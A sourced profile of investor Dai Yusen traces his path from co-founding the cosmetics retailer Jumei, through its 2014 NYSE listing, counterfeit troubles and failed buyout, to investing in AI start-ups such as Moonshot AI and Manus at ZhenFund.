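# Dai Yusen: from Jumei co-founder to ZhenFund managing partner

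## Who is Dai Yusen, and how was Jumei built?

Dai Yusen (戴雨森; Yusen Dai in English-language filings) is a Chinese technology investor and a managing partner at ZhenFund, a firm that backs start-ups at their earliest stage. He previously co-founded Jumei, an online cosmetics retailer that listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2014 and later lost most of its market value. He joined ZhenFund in 2017 and now invests mainly in artificial intelligence. ZhenFund lists the Chinese AI developer Moonshot AI among his investments.

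Dai's career is of interest partly because he has been on both sides of the same kind of deal. Bob Xu, one of ZhenFund's founders, was an early backer of Dai's own start-up, which by Dai's account every other investor the founders met had turned down. Dai now makes that sort of bet on other people and explains his reasoning in public, where outsiders can check it. The Jumei years are easier to check than most founders' stories because Jumei sold shares to the American public, and so had to publish its accounts, its main shareholders and short biographies of the people in charge. But much of the account of how the company began comes from the founders themselves.

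### From Tsinghua to a failed first project

Dai earned a bachelor's degree in industrial engineering from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2008, then studied management science and engineering at Stanford from 2008 to 2009, according to Jumei's *Form F-1* (2014), the prospectus the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 11 April 2014. His biography there lists no Stanford degree, whereas Chen Ou, Jumei's founder and chief executive, has a Stanford MBA from 2009, so it seems that Chen graduated and Dai left without a degree. ZhenFund gives Dai's age at the time as 22, which fits the age of 27 in the prospectus five years later.

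Chen was the more experienced of the two. As a student in Singapore he had founded Garena, an online games platform, according to China Daily's *China's 'Mark Zuckerbergs' find fortune, fame* (2012), a reprint of a report by the state news agency Xinhua. In August 2009 Chen and two co-founders set up a company in Beijing called Reemake Media. Jumei leaves the co-founders unnamed in its summary of the company's history, but the shareholder list gives them away: Chen held 82.30% of Reemake, and Dai and one Hui Liu held 8.85% each. A market-data profile, Zonebourse's *Ou Chen*, names the same three people as Jumei's founders. (Hui Liu is easy to confuse with Huipu Liu, a senior vice president who arrived only in 2012.)

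Their first project at Reemake was running advertisements in online games, according to the South China Morning Post's *Who is Jumei founder Chen Ou, the Chinese millennial entrepreneur*. The article isn't fully reliable, since it gives Jumei's listing as Nasdaq in one paragraph and the New York Stock Exchange in another. But games advertising is a plausible first idea for someone who had just come from a games company, and the name "Media" fits advertising better than cosmetics.

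Dai recalls on ZhenFund's website that "our business model was far from reliable." By his account, well-known venture capitalists turned the founders down before Bob Xu gave them $200,000. Six months later the project had failed and they had RMB 300,000 left, about $44,000 at the exchange rate of the time. If Xu's money was all they had, they had spent nearly four-fifths of it.

They opened the cosmetics site in March 2010, seven months after forming the company. The filing's dates are therefore consistent with Dai's six months, but only if the founders found their next idea quickly. China Daily noted that none of the three men had experience in e-commerce or selling cosmetics. The South China Morning Post describes Reemake as a failed company and Jumei as the next one, which is slightly wrong. The founders dropped their earlier product but kept the company, Reemake Media, which opened the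 new site and still held Jumei's internet licence, domain names and trademarks in 2014.

### What Bob Xu bought

Xu's cheque was an angel investment, meaning a small, very early investment in a company that may have no product or revenue yet. He had become known for co-founding New Oriental, an English-teaching business that listed in New York, and was backing young founders before ZhenFund began in 2011. The 2009 money therefore came from Xu himself, not from the fund Dai later joined.

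Jumei's prospectus partly supports the story. On 8 April 2011, Jumei sold about 10.0 million ordinary shares to two angel investors for $0.2 million in total. A company wholly owned by Xu bought 7.7 million of them, and an unnamed individual bought the rest. The total matches Dai's figure, but it covers two investors, and the date is more than a year and a half too late to fit the story.

The date probably reflects paperwork. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so the founders incorporated a separate company in the Cayman Islands in August 2010 to take foreign money, and that company later gained control of Reemake through contracts instead of shares. Anyone who had invested in the Beijing venture in 2009 would have needed shares in the new company. The angels paid about 2 cents a share, while funds of Sequoia Capital China, a large venture capital firm, paid 25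 cents for preferred shares on the same day. Preferred shares carry extra rights, but a gap that wide also suggests that the angels' price had been set earlier.

If both angels paid the same price per share, Xu invested roughly $150,000. Either Dai rounded up, or the $200,000 in the story includes the second investor's money. At Jumei's IPO price three years later, Xu's angel shares were worth about $169 million, more than 800 times the full $200,000.

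Later investors were easy to persuade. Sequoia was lending Jumei money by November 2010, eight months after the site opened. Jumei raised $13 million in two funding rounds in 2011, and nothing more from private investors before its listing.

### How the shop made money

Jumei began as a group-buying site for cosmetics, a format in which a website offers short-lived discounts to a crowd of buyers. By 2014 the company had a grander name for the core of its business, "curated sales", along with two other ways of selling. Jumei's prospectus describes all three in some detail:

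- **Curated sales.** Staff picked more than 100 beauty products a day and put each on sale for one to three days, with descriptions and customer reviews. Jumei mostly bought the goods and resold them.
- **Online shopping mall.** A wider range of beauty products stayed on sale for the long term. It grew from over 800 items in 2011 to 10,200 in 2013.
- **Flash sales.** Outside merchants sold clothing, bags and household goods at deep discounts, usually for five days, and shipped the orders themselves. Jumei hosted over 9,100 of these events in 2013.

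Jumei counted the full sale price as revenue when it bought and resold a product, but only its fee when another merchant sold the product through its site. Online retailers therefore also report gross merchandise volume (GMV), the total value of goods sold through a platform, which can be much larger than revenue. Jumei published a stricter version, "net GMV", which excludes value-added tax, returned goods and coupons, but includes delivery fees.

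The table gives the audited figures for 2011 to 2013 from the prospectus. The 2014 column comes from the unaudited results that Jumei (2015) released the following March. Monetary figures are in millions of US dollars.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net revenues | 21.8 | 233.2 | 483.0 | 632.9 |
| from reselling goods | 3.3 | 209.1 | 413.1 | 546.4 |
| from merchants' fees | 18.5 | 24.2 | 69.9 | 86.5 |
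| Net GMV | 92.3 | 327.3 | 816.6 | 1,070 |
| Active customers (millions) | 1.3 | 4.8 | 10.5 | 13.3 |

Jumei's revenue rose more than tenfold in 2012, but much of the increase came from a change in what counted as revenue. In 2011 Jumei earned most of its revenue from fees paid by other merchants, and in 2012 it switched to buying and reselling products. Net GMV is a better measure of the shop's growth because the switch affects it far less, and it still grew very fast, by about three and a half times. In 2013 revenue understated growth, with net GMV growing faster.

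The company also became profitable, going from a loss of $4.0 million in 2011 to profits of $8.1 million in 2012 and $25.0 million in 2013. The 2013 profit was after a one-off charge of $30.2 million for share awards. Repeat customers placed almost nine in ten orders that year.

Jumei described itself as China's largest online beauty retailer, with 22.1% of the market by GMV in 2013, over two and a half times the share of its nearest rival. The market share comes from a report that Jumei commissioned from the research firm Frost & Sullivan, so it deserves a little caution. Counting only online sales also makes Jumei look more dominant, because about a tenth of China's beauty sales took place online that year.

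### What Dai ran

Customers would have associated Jumei with Chen. He starred in its ads, appeared on television and told Xinhua that using his own face had saved the company about RMB 100 million in advertising, China Daily reported. A video ad the company made in-house in 2013 drew about five million views within three months, and a three-day anniversary sale that March brought in more than two million orders.

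Dai was vice president of products from the start and also sat on the board, but it is harder to establish what his job involved. An undated online profile entitled *Yusen Dai* credits him with product design and development, operations, online marketing and the management of several product categories. It reads like a biography an investment firm would supply about its own partner, so it is weak evidence of how much Dai contributed to Jumei's success.

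If the description is right, though, Dai probably deserves some of the credit for Jumei's move to phones, since a head of products would normally have played a large role in it. Jumei launched its mobile platform in May 2012. Mobile sales made up 10.8% of GMV in the last quarter of that year, 38.4% a year later and about 49% in the first quarter of 2014. No filing identifies who led the move, and Chinese shoppers in general were switching to smartphones at the same time.

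### The listing

Jumei sold its shares in New York as American depositary shares (ADSs), which are US-traded securities that represent shares in a foreign company. Each Jumei ADS represented one ordinary share. Jumei first planned to raise up to $400 million. After the investment firm General Atlantic agreed to invest $150 million privately, Jumei cut the public sale to 9.5 million ADSs at $19.50 to $21.50 each, as Burroughs reported in *General Atlantic to invest $150m in China's Jumei alongside IPO* (2014).

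Demand was strong enough to push both numbers back up. On 16 May 2014, Jumei (2014) announced a sale of 11.14 million ADSs at $22, above the range, for $245.1 million. General Atlantic paid the same price, and the two deals closed together, according to *Firm Represents Underwriters in US$245.1 Million NYSE IPO of Jumei International Holding* (2014), a notice from the underwriters' lawyers, Simpson Thacher. The deals brought in a total of $395 million, almost exactly the original target.

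The shares opened at $27.25 that day and closed up 9.91%, according to China Daily's *China's Jumei soars on US market trading debut* (2014). The new shares brought the total from 125.2 million to about 143 million, so the company was worth roughly $3.1 billion at the offer price and $3.9 billion at the opening price. ZhenFund's statement that Jumei listed at a value of $4 billion is therefore fair if it is based on the opening price.

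According to Wang and Uslay's business-school teaching case *Jumei* (2018), Chen, at 31, became the youngest chief executive of any company on the exchange. Dai was 27 or slightly older. His 7.9 million shares, 6.3% of the company before the offering, were worth about $174 million at the offer price.

Control was another thing entirely. Jumei created two classes of share with the same claim on dividends but different votes. Class A shares, which the public bought, carried one vote each. Class B shares carried ten, and only Chen and Dai held them. Jumei's prospectus leaves the resulting percentages blank because the company had not yet fixed the size of the sale, but the final numbers allow a fairly close estimate:

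- Chen held 50.9 million class B shares, or 509 million votes.
- Dai held 7.9 million class B shares, or 79 million votes.
- Everyone else held about 84 million class A shares, with one vote each.

That gave Chen around 76% of the votes with under 36% of the shares, and Dai around 12% of the votes. Dai had more votes than any outside investor, including Sequoia, but could not block Chen's decisions. Before the listing, Chen had the right to appoint three directors and used it to put Dai on the board.

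### Did Jumei ever have RMB 10 billion in revenue?

ZhenFund writes that Jumei "grew to RMB 10 billion in annual revenue" and went public in 2014. This is the firm's wording, not a quotation from Dai. The order suggests that Jumei had reached that size by the time it listed, but its revenue was still far lower.

In 2013, the last full year before the listing, Jumei's audited revenue was $483.0 million, or about RMB 2.9 billion at the exchange rate in the prospectus. Net GMV, which measures goods sold, was about RMB 5 billion that year, so the claim is wrong by that measure too. In 2014 revenue reached roughly RMB 3.9 billion and net GMV perhaps RMB 6.6 billion.

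The closest match to ZhenFund's figure is 2015, when Jumei's revenue rose 88.9% to RMB 7.3 billion, according to Cosmetics Business' *China's Jumei sees revenues shoot up 88.9%* (2016), which cites the company's annual report. That is still more than a quarter short of RMB 10 billion. But in the first quarter of 2015, Jumei (2015) reported net GMV of $326.5 million on revenue of $250.6 million, about 1.3 times as much. If that ratio held all year, net GMV was about RMB 9.5 billion, and adding back the tax, returns and coupons could plausibly bring the total above 10 billion. One quarter is limited evidence for a whole year, but the most likely explanation is that ZhenFund reported the value of goods sold in 2015, the year after the listing, as revenue.

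## What happened after Jumei's listing, and how did Dai become an investor?

ZhenFund's claim that Jumei's value "dropped by 90%" after the listing is better supported. At the end of August 2017, about a month after Dai left, one shareholder put Jumei's market value at $479 million, according to Lee's *Troubled Jumei doubles down on Ankerbox amid shareholder turmoil* (2017). That is 88% below the $4 billion ZhenFund gives for the listing, and about 92% below the shares' peak in August 2014.

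Fake goods started Jumei's trouble, but the company's remedy seems to have cost its shareholders more than the scandal itself. The usual explanation for Jumei's fall is the fakes. Caixin's *Consumer Group Criticizes Online Platforms for Fakes* (2018), for example, connects it to "counterfeit goods scandals".

### Fake watches and an expensive remedy

In July 2014, two months after the listing, Chinese media reported that a merchant had sold fake luxury goods, such as watches, on several shopping sites, including Jumei and the much larger JD.com. The South China Morning Post reported that Jumei had apologised, shut the merchant's store and accepted returns unconditionally, but was still trying to work out how the merchant had produced a full set of authentication and customs papers.

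Jumei's shares fell by more than 50% after the revelations, as Digital Commerce 360 wrote, but not immediately. On the day of the apology they lost 4.18% and closed at $30.28, still above the $22 offer price. They then rose to their peak of $39.45 on 18 August.

The big losses came after September, when Jumei began pulling beauty products out of its marketplace, where outside merchants sold goods and paid Jumei a fee. Jumei would instead buy and resell the products itself. Pauley (2017) describes these events in *Lu v. Jumei International Holding Limited et al*, a US court ruling on a lawsuit by Jumei investors. The marketplace had handled 57% of the value of goods sold in the first quarter of 2014, and its fees were very profitable because Jumei had no stock to pay for. On 18 November Jumei reported lower margins and attributed them to the switch. Three days later its shares were at $18.13.

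The investors argued that Jumei must have planned the switch before the listing and should have told them. Judge Pauley dismissed the case in January 2017 because they had offered no facts to show that anyone at Jumei knew of such a plan in May 2014. Jumei had also warned buyers about counterfeits at length. The judge wrote that counterfeiting "ultimately forced Jumei to wind down its beauty-products marketplace". A ruling at that stage takes the investors' version of events as given, so this isn't a finding after a trial, but Jumei's own account is much the same. According to Jumei's *Form 20-F*, its annual report for 2017, the company made the change to guarantee authentic products, and this hurt its finances from 2014 onwards.

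The accounts in that report show the damage. Amounts are in millions of RMB, and the margins are calculated from the reported revenue and gross profit.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net revenues | 2,991 | 3,888 | 7,343 | 6,277 | 5,817 |
| from marketplace and other services | 435 | 532 | 230 | 102 | 183 |
| Gross margin | 41.3% | 39.5% | 28.8% | 27.9% | 22.2% |
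| Storage and delivery costs | 367 | 435 | 949 | 770 | 581 |
| Operating profit or loss | 239 | 365 | 151 | 132 | −38 |

Jumei's gross profit rose by 38% in 2015, even though its gross margin fell. Resold goods count towards revenue at their full price, so the margin on them is lower even if Jumei earns the same amount on each lipstick. But operating costs rose by 68%, with storage and delivery costs more than doubling, so operating profit fell by more than half.

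Jumei's shares gained 26% in March 2015, to $17.26, as investors came to think the worst was over. One analyst said that "counterfeit products are no longer an issue", according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Business of Fashion. Jumei then lost RMB 86.9 million in the third quarter, against a profit of RMB 120 million a year earlier, Inside Retail Asia reported. By mid-February 2016 the shares were below $6.

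Buying its own inventory did not end the accusations against Jumei. In February 2018, after Dai had left, the government-backed China Consumers Association accused the company of selling fake Estée Lauder skincare directly rather than through a merchant. Jumei denied it and said the association lacked complete proof, Caixin reported.

### Taxes and competitors

A tax change in April 2016 can help explain why Jumei's total revenue fell that year, but its shares had already lost most of their value by then. In September 2014 Jumei had launched Jumei Global, a channel for Chinese shoppers to buy goods from overseas. Customs waived the import tax on small orders, so shoppers paid no import tax on an order of baby products under about RMB 500. In 2016 the government ended this waiver and charged most such goods roughly 12%. Jumei blamed the change for lower sales at Jumei Global.

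Competition is the least documented of the causes. In its annual report, Jumei named Alibaba, JD.com and the discount retailer Vipshop among its rivals and warned that it might lose customers, but the warning doesn't show that it had lost any. Still, Jumei's revenue fell in 2016 and 2017 while online shopping in China was growing quickly, so some customers were probably going elsewhere.

Dai was a director and head of products during most of this period. No filing or news report ties him to the marketplace decision in particular, and Chen had enough votes to make it alone.

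### The offer at $7

On 17 February 2016 Chen, Dai and three Sequoia funds offered to buy out Jumei's public shareholders and end its listing. They proposed to pay $7 in cash for each ADS, which valued Jumei at about $1 billion and was 19.8% above the previous day's closing price, according to AVCJ, a private equity publication. The offer was also 68% below the $22 that investors had paid at the listing less than two years earlier. Those who had held on since then would have had to accept the loss, with no chance of a recovery.

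Chen gave staff three reasons for taking Jumei private in an internal letter, according to Liao's *Chinese E-Retailer Jumei CEO Offers 10% of IPO Price to Privatize Firm* (2020): the shares were undervalued, a private company could make longer-term decisions, and the move would be like starting up again. About three dozen US-listed Chinese companies announced similar plans around that time, many hoping for a higher valuation on a Chinese exchange.

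Dai was still a director and vice president of products at Jumei in 2016, according to Chen and Dai's *Schedule 13D* (2016), a disclosure that US rules require of large shareholders with plans for a company. He owned 7.9 million shares, or 5.4% of the company, through a British Virgin Islands holding company, so he had sold few if any shares since the listing.

At $7 those shares were worth $55 million, down from $174 million at the offer price. But Dai was on the buying side, so a low price was in his interest. The public shareholders were in a weak position because the bidders together held 54.4% of the shares and 90.1% of the votes.

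The offer of $7 a share was arguably too low. Jumei ended 2015 with nearly $400 million in cash, about $2.70 a share, and the bidders needed roughly $470 million to buy everyone else out, so they were getting the business itself rather cheaply. But the price was also more than 50 times Jumei's 2015 profit, which is expensive unless profits recover, and Jumei's did not.

### Heng Ren's complaints

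The bid then remained unresolved for a year and a half. At the end of August 2017, Heng Ren Investments, a US shareholder, published an angry letter about it. The letter was addressed to Chen, Dai and Neil Shen, the head of Sequoia Capital China, according to Yicai Global. Dai had left Jumei a month earlier but was still one of the bidders.

Heng Ren wrote that $7 "substantially undervalues the company". It complained that Jumei had gone 22 months without meaningful communication with shareholders, and that $397 million of market value had disappeared since the bid. It also objected to Jumei spending $14.3 million on a television series and $44.8 million on 60% of Ankerbox, which rented out portable phone chargers. It wanted a special dividend of $1.50 a share, or $225 million. By Heng Ren's figures, the dividend would have used more than two-thirds of Jumei's cash.

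Jumei bought the rest of Ankerbox that same week. Chen replied on the social network Weibo that the dividend proposal might be considered selfish and that the new businesses would bring Jumei more customers, according to Shen's *Jumei responds to investors doubts over acquisition of Ankerbox* (2017). He also denied that management had become unreachable. Ryan Roberts, an analyst at the research firm MCM Partners, said Heng Ren had "some valid complaints", Caixin reported in *Activist Investor Chases U.S.-Listed China Buyout ‘Zombies’* (2017).

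The complaint about communication seems stronger than the one about price. Leaving an offer open for 18 months without completing or dropping it is a poor way to treat shareholders. But with the shares at about half the offer price, anyone able to sell at $7 would have done well.

The bidders withdrew on 27 November 2017. Jumei explained that its situation had stabilised and its new businesses were starting to produce results, according to Yang's *E-commerce Firm Jumei Scraps Privatization Plan* (2017). That is hard to reconcile with the results for 2017, when revenue fell again and Jumei made a net loss of RMB 37 million. Caixin's *Founder of Cosmetics Retailer Jumei Launches Buyout Bid* (2020) instead attributes the withdrawal to the backlash over the price. A simpler explanation is that the shares were trading at around $3.36, so the bidders would have paid twice the market price, and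 a lower offer would have angered the critics further.

Chen took Jumei private without Dai in April 2020, at the equivalent of $2 per original ADS, as Liao reported in *Chinese Beauty E-Tailer Jumei Youpin Exits NYSE at a Discount* (2020).

### From Jumei to ZhenFund

Dai resigned as director and vice president on 26 July 2017, "for personal reasons". On 7 August, China Daily reported that he had joined ZhenFund as a partner. The report came only 12 days after he resigned, so he had probably arranged the new job beforehand.

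On ZhenFund's website, Dai says he joined because Bob Xu and the firm had been "my mentors and family" through Jumei's good and bad years. The firm adds that he hopes to help other founders avoid the mistakes he made. Loyalty is a good reason to choose ZhenFund over another investor, but it doesn't explain why he left Jumei when he did, with revenue falling and his own bid unresolved. Xu was still a Jumei shareholder when the bid was announced, and wasn't among the bidders. If the bid had succeeded, Dai would have bought out his future boss at 350 times what Xu's company had paid for its shares.

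Dai kept shares in Jumei after leaving his job. When he signed the notice of withdrawal, Chen and Dai's *Schedule 13D (Amendment No. 1)* (2017), he still held 7.85 million shares, worth about $26 million. That was only about 58,000 fewer than in February 2016. He seems to have begun reducing his holding soon afterwards. At the end of 2017, there were exactly 6 million more class B shares than Chen had held in November. If Chen's holding hadn't changed, Dai had converted about 1.85 million of his class B shares into ordinary class A shares, which could trade in New York.

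### What ZhenFund does

Xu founded ZhenFund in 2011 with Victor Wang, another co-founder of New Oriental, and Anna Fang, a Stanford business graduate who became its chief executive. After New Oriental went public, former students began asking Xu to back their companies, which led to the idea for the fund. By late 2023, The Wire China was describing ZhenFund as one of China's largest angel investors.

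ZhenFund tries to be the first institutional investor in start-ups with Chinese founders, in China or abroad. Companies that young may have no accounts to study or customers to ask, so its staff talk mostly about judging people. "Character comes before capability," says Fangzhou Yao, a managing director. The Jumei investment makes this approach look good, since the founders' first project failed and their second made Xu a fortune. Investment firms like to tell such stories, but ZhenFund also acknowledges a failure, a once-promising company that collapsed within months, though it doesn't name it.

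ZhenFund's funds are now large for a firm that invests so early. Its seventh fund raised $400 million, and its eighth was about to close at around $300 million, according to ION Analytics' *ZhenFund to close eighth China VC fund on USD 300m*. People familiar with the eighth fund said that investors had offered more than ZhenFund wanted, and that it had set a lower limit partly because it planned to back fewer companies.

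That explanation is convenient for ZhenFund, which didn't comment, but it may well be true. Dollar funds for Chinese start-ups raised less than $6 billion in the three years from 2023 to 2025, compared with $17.2 billion in 2022 alone. Yet ZhenFund raised the fund in only about four months.

### Dai's investments outside AI

The companies on ZhenFund's list of Dai's investments are now mostly in AI, but a few are in other fields. ToSummer, a Chinese fragrance brand, is the closest of these to Jumei's old business. Party Animals is a multiplayer video game in which cartoonish animals fight each other, and Orienspace builds rockets. This variety may reflect ZhenFund's practice of putting founders ahead of industries.

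The list gives no dates, amounts or returns, so it can't show whether these were good investments or how early Dai made them. ZhenFund's best-known consumer investments are Xiaohongshu, a social network and shopping app, and the company behind the cosmetics brand Perfect Diary. The firm credits Fang, not Dai, with investing early in both.

ZhenFund doesn't say when it promoted Dai to managing partner. He was a partner in August 2017 and a managing partner by May 2024. Yuan Liu, who joined the firm three years before him, holds the same title.

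## How did Dai come to concentrate on AI, and which investments are Dai's?

Dai had been at ZhenFund for more than five years when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. He turned to AI soon afterwards, in the year or so before May 2024, according to the notes to an interview he gave that month. This timing is consistent with ZhenFund's description of his AI work, which first lists the founders Wang Huiwen and Yang Zhilin, who both started AI companies in 2023.

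ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one and repeats. If someone asks for the capital of China, it may give a 99% probability to "Bei", the start of "Beijing", but the next word of a novel is much harder to predict. Yang gave this example in a February 2024 interview that appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*.

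Yang's company, Moonshot AI, is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several other companies Dai has invested in make agents or the software that models need to run. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out the steps toward a goal with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser.

### Everyone turned at once

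Dai was one of many who turned to AI in 2023. The journalist 刘, in *ChatGPT能让TMT投资“借尸还魂”吗?*, an article on whether ChatGPT could revive Chinese technology investing, admits to first expecting the chatbot to fade like the metaverse. Two months later, all of China seemed to be talking about it. Shares in the security company 360 rose by the daily limit, although 360 had said a week earlier that its technology was only slightly better than GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

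ZhenFund was paying attention too. *ChatGPT*, an undated set of slides by Dai's colleague 林, introduced the chatbot by comparing it with GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. But an interest in AI at that point is weak evidence of an investor's foresight, and whom Dai backed, and at what price, is better evidence.

Dai describes the founders he chooses in rather general terms. He says that he and they share "the courage to embrace technological innovation, the refusal to settle" and a determination to shape their own destiny, which most founders would say of themselves. His actual choices are more informative. Before he backed them, Wang had helped build one of China's largest internet companies and Yang was a leading AI researcher. Both were much more conventional bets than Dai himself was when Bob Xu backed him in 2009.

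### Wang Huiwen's company

Wang was a co-founder and former senior vice president of Meituan, the Chinese food delivery company. In February 2023 he announced that he would build China's answer to OpenAI, and he put his own money into the company, Light Years Beyond. He wanted top researchers who believed fanatically that AI would change the world and who would make sure it benefited humanity. A vice president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, joined within days.

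Investors were just as keen. An investor told 刘 that venture capital firms could only "take a number", meaning they could tell Wang how much they hoped to invest but could not find out how many shares they would get. Wang had commitments of more than $300 million on those terms. On his profile on the social network Jike, he described himself at the time as "currently studying artificial intelligence".

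This is almost purely a bet on a person. ZhenFund likes to judge founders before businesses, but an investor can't judge whether a founder is worth backing without knowing the price.

The venture ended within five months. Wang left Meituan's board in late June 2023 for health reasons, and a few days later Meituan agreed to buy Light Years Beyond for about RMB 2.07 billion (roughly $285 million). That was close to the net cash the company still held, so its backers probably got back about what they had put in. Wang's illness was bad luck, and the company hadn't existed long enough to show whether Dai was right about him.

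### Moonshot AI

Yang studied at Tsinghua, like Dai, then earned a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University and worked at Google Brain and Meta AI. He was the first author of Transformer-XL, a widely cited paper on making language models take more text into account at once. ZhenFund's only stated reason for backing him is that he is "visionary". His research is a more specific reason, because Moonshot's first product grew out of the same problem.

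That product could take in 200,000 Chinese characters at a time, enough for the science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Claude, from the American developer Anthropic, could then take in about 80,000, according to the start-up funding site 扬帆创投 (2024). Yang thought of a large model as a new kind of computer, which would need a large memory. If the memory could hold everything a user had ever told the model, he argued, the model could adapt to that person without retraining.

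ZhenFund does not say when or in which round it invested in Moonshot. 扬帆创投 names Sequoia Capital China, now called HSG, as an investor from the angel round onwards. ZhenFund usually invests very early, so it may well have invested at about the same time. The timing matters a great deal for its return, because Moonshot started out with $50 million in early 2023 and was worth about $2.5 billion a year later.

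The table gives Moonshot's main funding rounds, leaving out those between early 2024 and May 2026.

| When | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | $50 million | not given |
| October 2023 | nearly $300 million | not given |
| Early 2024 | $1 billion | about $2.5 billion |
| May–June 2026 | over $2 billion | $20 billion |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |
| August 2026 onwards | still open in September | $50 billion |

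The figures up to 2024 are from 扬帆创投. The $20 billion valuation comes from the technology outlet 钛媒体's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元*, which reported in June 2026 that the round had just closed. This is probably the same round as the $2 billion raised from Meituan, China Mobile and others, which China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) dates to May. The July figures come from *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. Moonshot had wanted to raise only $1 billion to $2 billion that month. The last row is from TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026).

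Moonshot's valuation therefore rose 14-fold between early 2024 and July 2026. Early investors gained less than that on each share because Moonshot kept issuing new shares.

Part of the excitement in July was about Kimi K3, Moonshot's latest model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and Moonshot released them on 27 July for anyone to download. The model performed nearly as well as the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and its debut set off a fall in technology shares. Demand was so strong that Moonshot ran short of computing power.

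But the valuation had already reached $20 billion before K3 came out, so revenue must be part of the explanation. 钛媒体 reported that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue (current sales projected over a year) passed $300 million in mid-June. More than 70% of revenue came from developers paying to use the model in their own software. That is a big change from early 2024, when 扬帆创投 named a focus on consumers as one of the company's three defining features. The change fits ZhenFund's case for backing people over plans, as does Jumei, which also made its money from something other than its founders' first idea.

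At a $50 billion valuation, investors would be paying over 160 times Moonshot's June revenue rate. K3 has probably raised revenue a lot since then, and rival DeepSeek is valued even higher, at around $74 billion. But Moonshot would still need years of very fast growth to justify the price.

Moonshot filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in early September 2026 and hopes to raise $3 billion. It was also considering listing in Shanghai at the same time, because it needs cash and Hong Kong has a long queue for listings, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*.

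### Genspark, YouWare and vLLM

Dai's smaller AI investments are mostly in products that use language models:

- Genspark began as an AI search engine and now makes an agent for office work, such as research, slides and spreadsheets.
- YouWare lets people who can't program build and share small apps and websites by describing what they want.
- vLLM is free, open-source software from the University of California, Berkeley, that manages a server's memory so that a language model can answer more requests at once. Its creators have since set up a company, Inferact, to build a business on it.

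Genspark and YouWare benefit when other companies' models get better or cheaper, but the companies that make those models can also build competing products. vLLM faces less of this risk because it can run models from many developers.

### Whose deals?

ZhenFund credits two of Dai's colleagues with its investments in Manus, an AI agent, and HeyGen, which makes videos with AI-generated presenters, although Dai often speaks about both in public. Yuan Liu wrote the first cheque to Manus, and Emma Yin invested early in HeyGen. Liu's listed investments also include Typeless and Macaron, and Yin's include Opus Clip.

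ZhenFund credits Liu with "first checks", but describes Dai as backing founders and investing in companies, which doesn't imply that he invested first. Investment firms usually make decisions as a group, so Dai probably had some say in the Manus deal, and Liu in the Moonshot deal. But Moonshot is much stronger evidence of Dai's own judgement than Manus is.

### Manus and Meta

Manus has come closer to a large payout than any other ZhenFund investment, but the Chinese government cancelled its sale. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025 as an agent that could browse the web and write reports by itself. Butterfly Effect built the software that turns Western companies' language models into an agent, but didn't train a model of its own.

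Manus reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue within eight months, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). In May 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment. Butterfly Effect then closed its China offices, laid off staff and re-incorporated in Singapore, which let it avoid US limits on investing in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

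Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion, at least four times its earlier valuation of $500 million. The valuation figure comes from China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

China's commerce ministry began examining the deal in January 2026. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered Meta to undo it on national security grounds, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Regulators objected to both the sale and the company's move to Singapore, because it had left without Chinese approval. Even the state-owned China Daily called it "a rare unwinding" of a cross-border technology deal in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

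Meta cut its ties with Manus in June. By July Tencent, the Chinese internet company, was discussing a plan with ZhenFund and HSG to buy Manus back for at least $2 billion, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta's Deal Falls Through* (2026). In August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since Meta's purchase.

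The company seems to have come through this surprisingly well. On 8 October 2026 Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million from the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, along with Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund (AsiaOne, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, 2026; this headline is also in Singapore dollars). It didn't disclose the valuation, but according to earlier reports it was seeking one of $4 billion, about twice what Meta paid. Manus has also launched Cue, an app that gives agents their own phone numbers and digital wallets, with spending limits that users set.

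### Two governments in the way

Manus ran into limits from both the US, which wants to keep American money and chips out of advanced Chinese AI, and China, which doesn't want Americans to control its AI companies.

US Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 bar Americans from funding Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and require them to report investments in some that develop smaller models. In the February 2024 interview, Yang said he was "quite confident" that Moonshot would build a model at 10^26 operations, ten times the limit, within a year, according to ChinaTalk.

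This is awkward for a firm like ZhenFund, which invests other people's money. An American pension fund or university can put money into a Chinese-run fund, but it needs a binding promise that the fund won't use that money for restricted deals. ZhenFund has therefore set up parallel funds, one for US investors and another for everyone else, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Venture Capital Boosting Parallel Funds for US Investors* (2026). Both can invest in a perfume brand, for example, but only the second can invest in a restricted AI company.

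The arrangement keeps American money in the firm, but it could leave US investors out of the deals Dai specialises in. It also means that only part of ZhenFund's fund is available for those deals.

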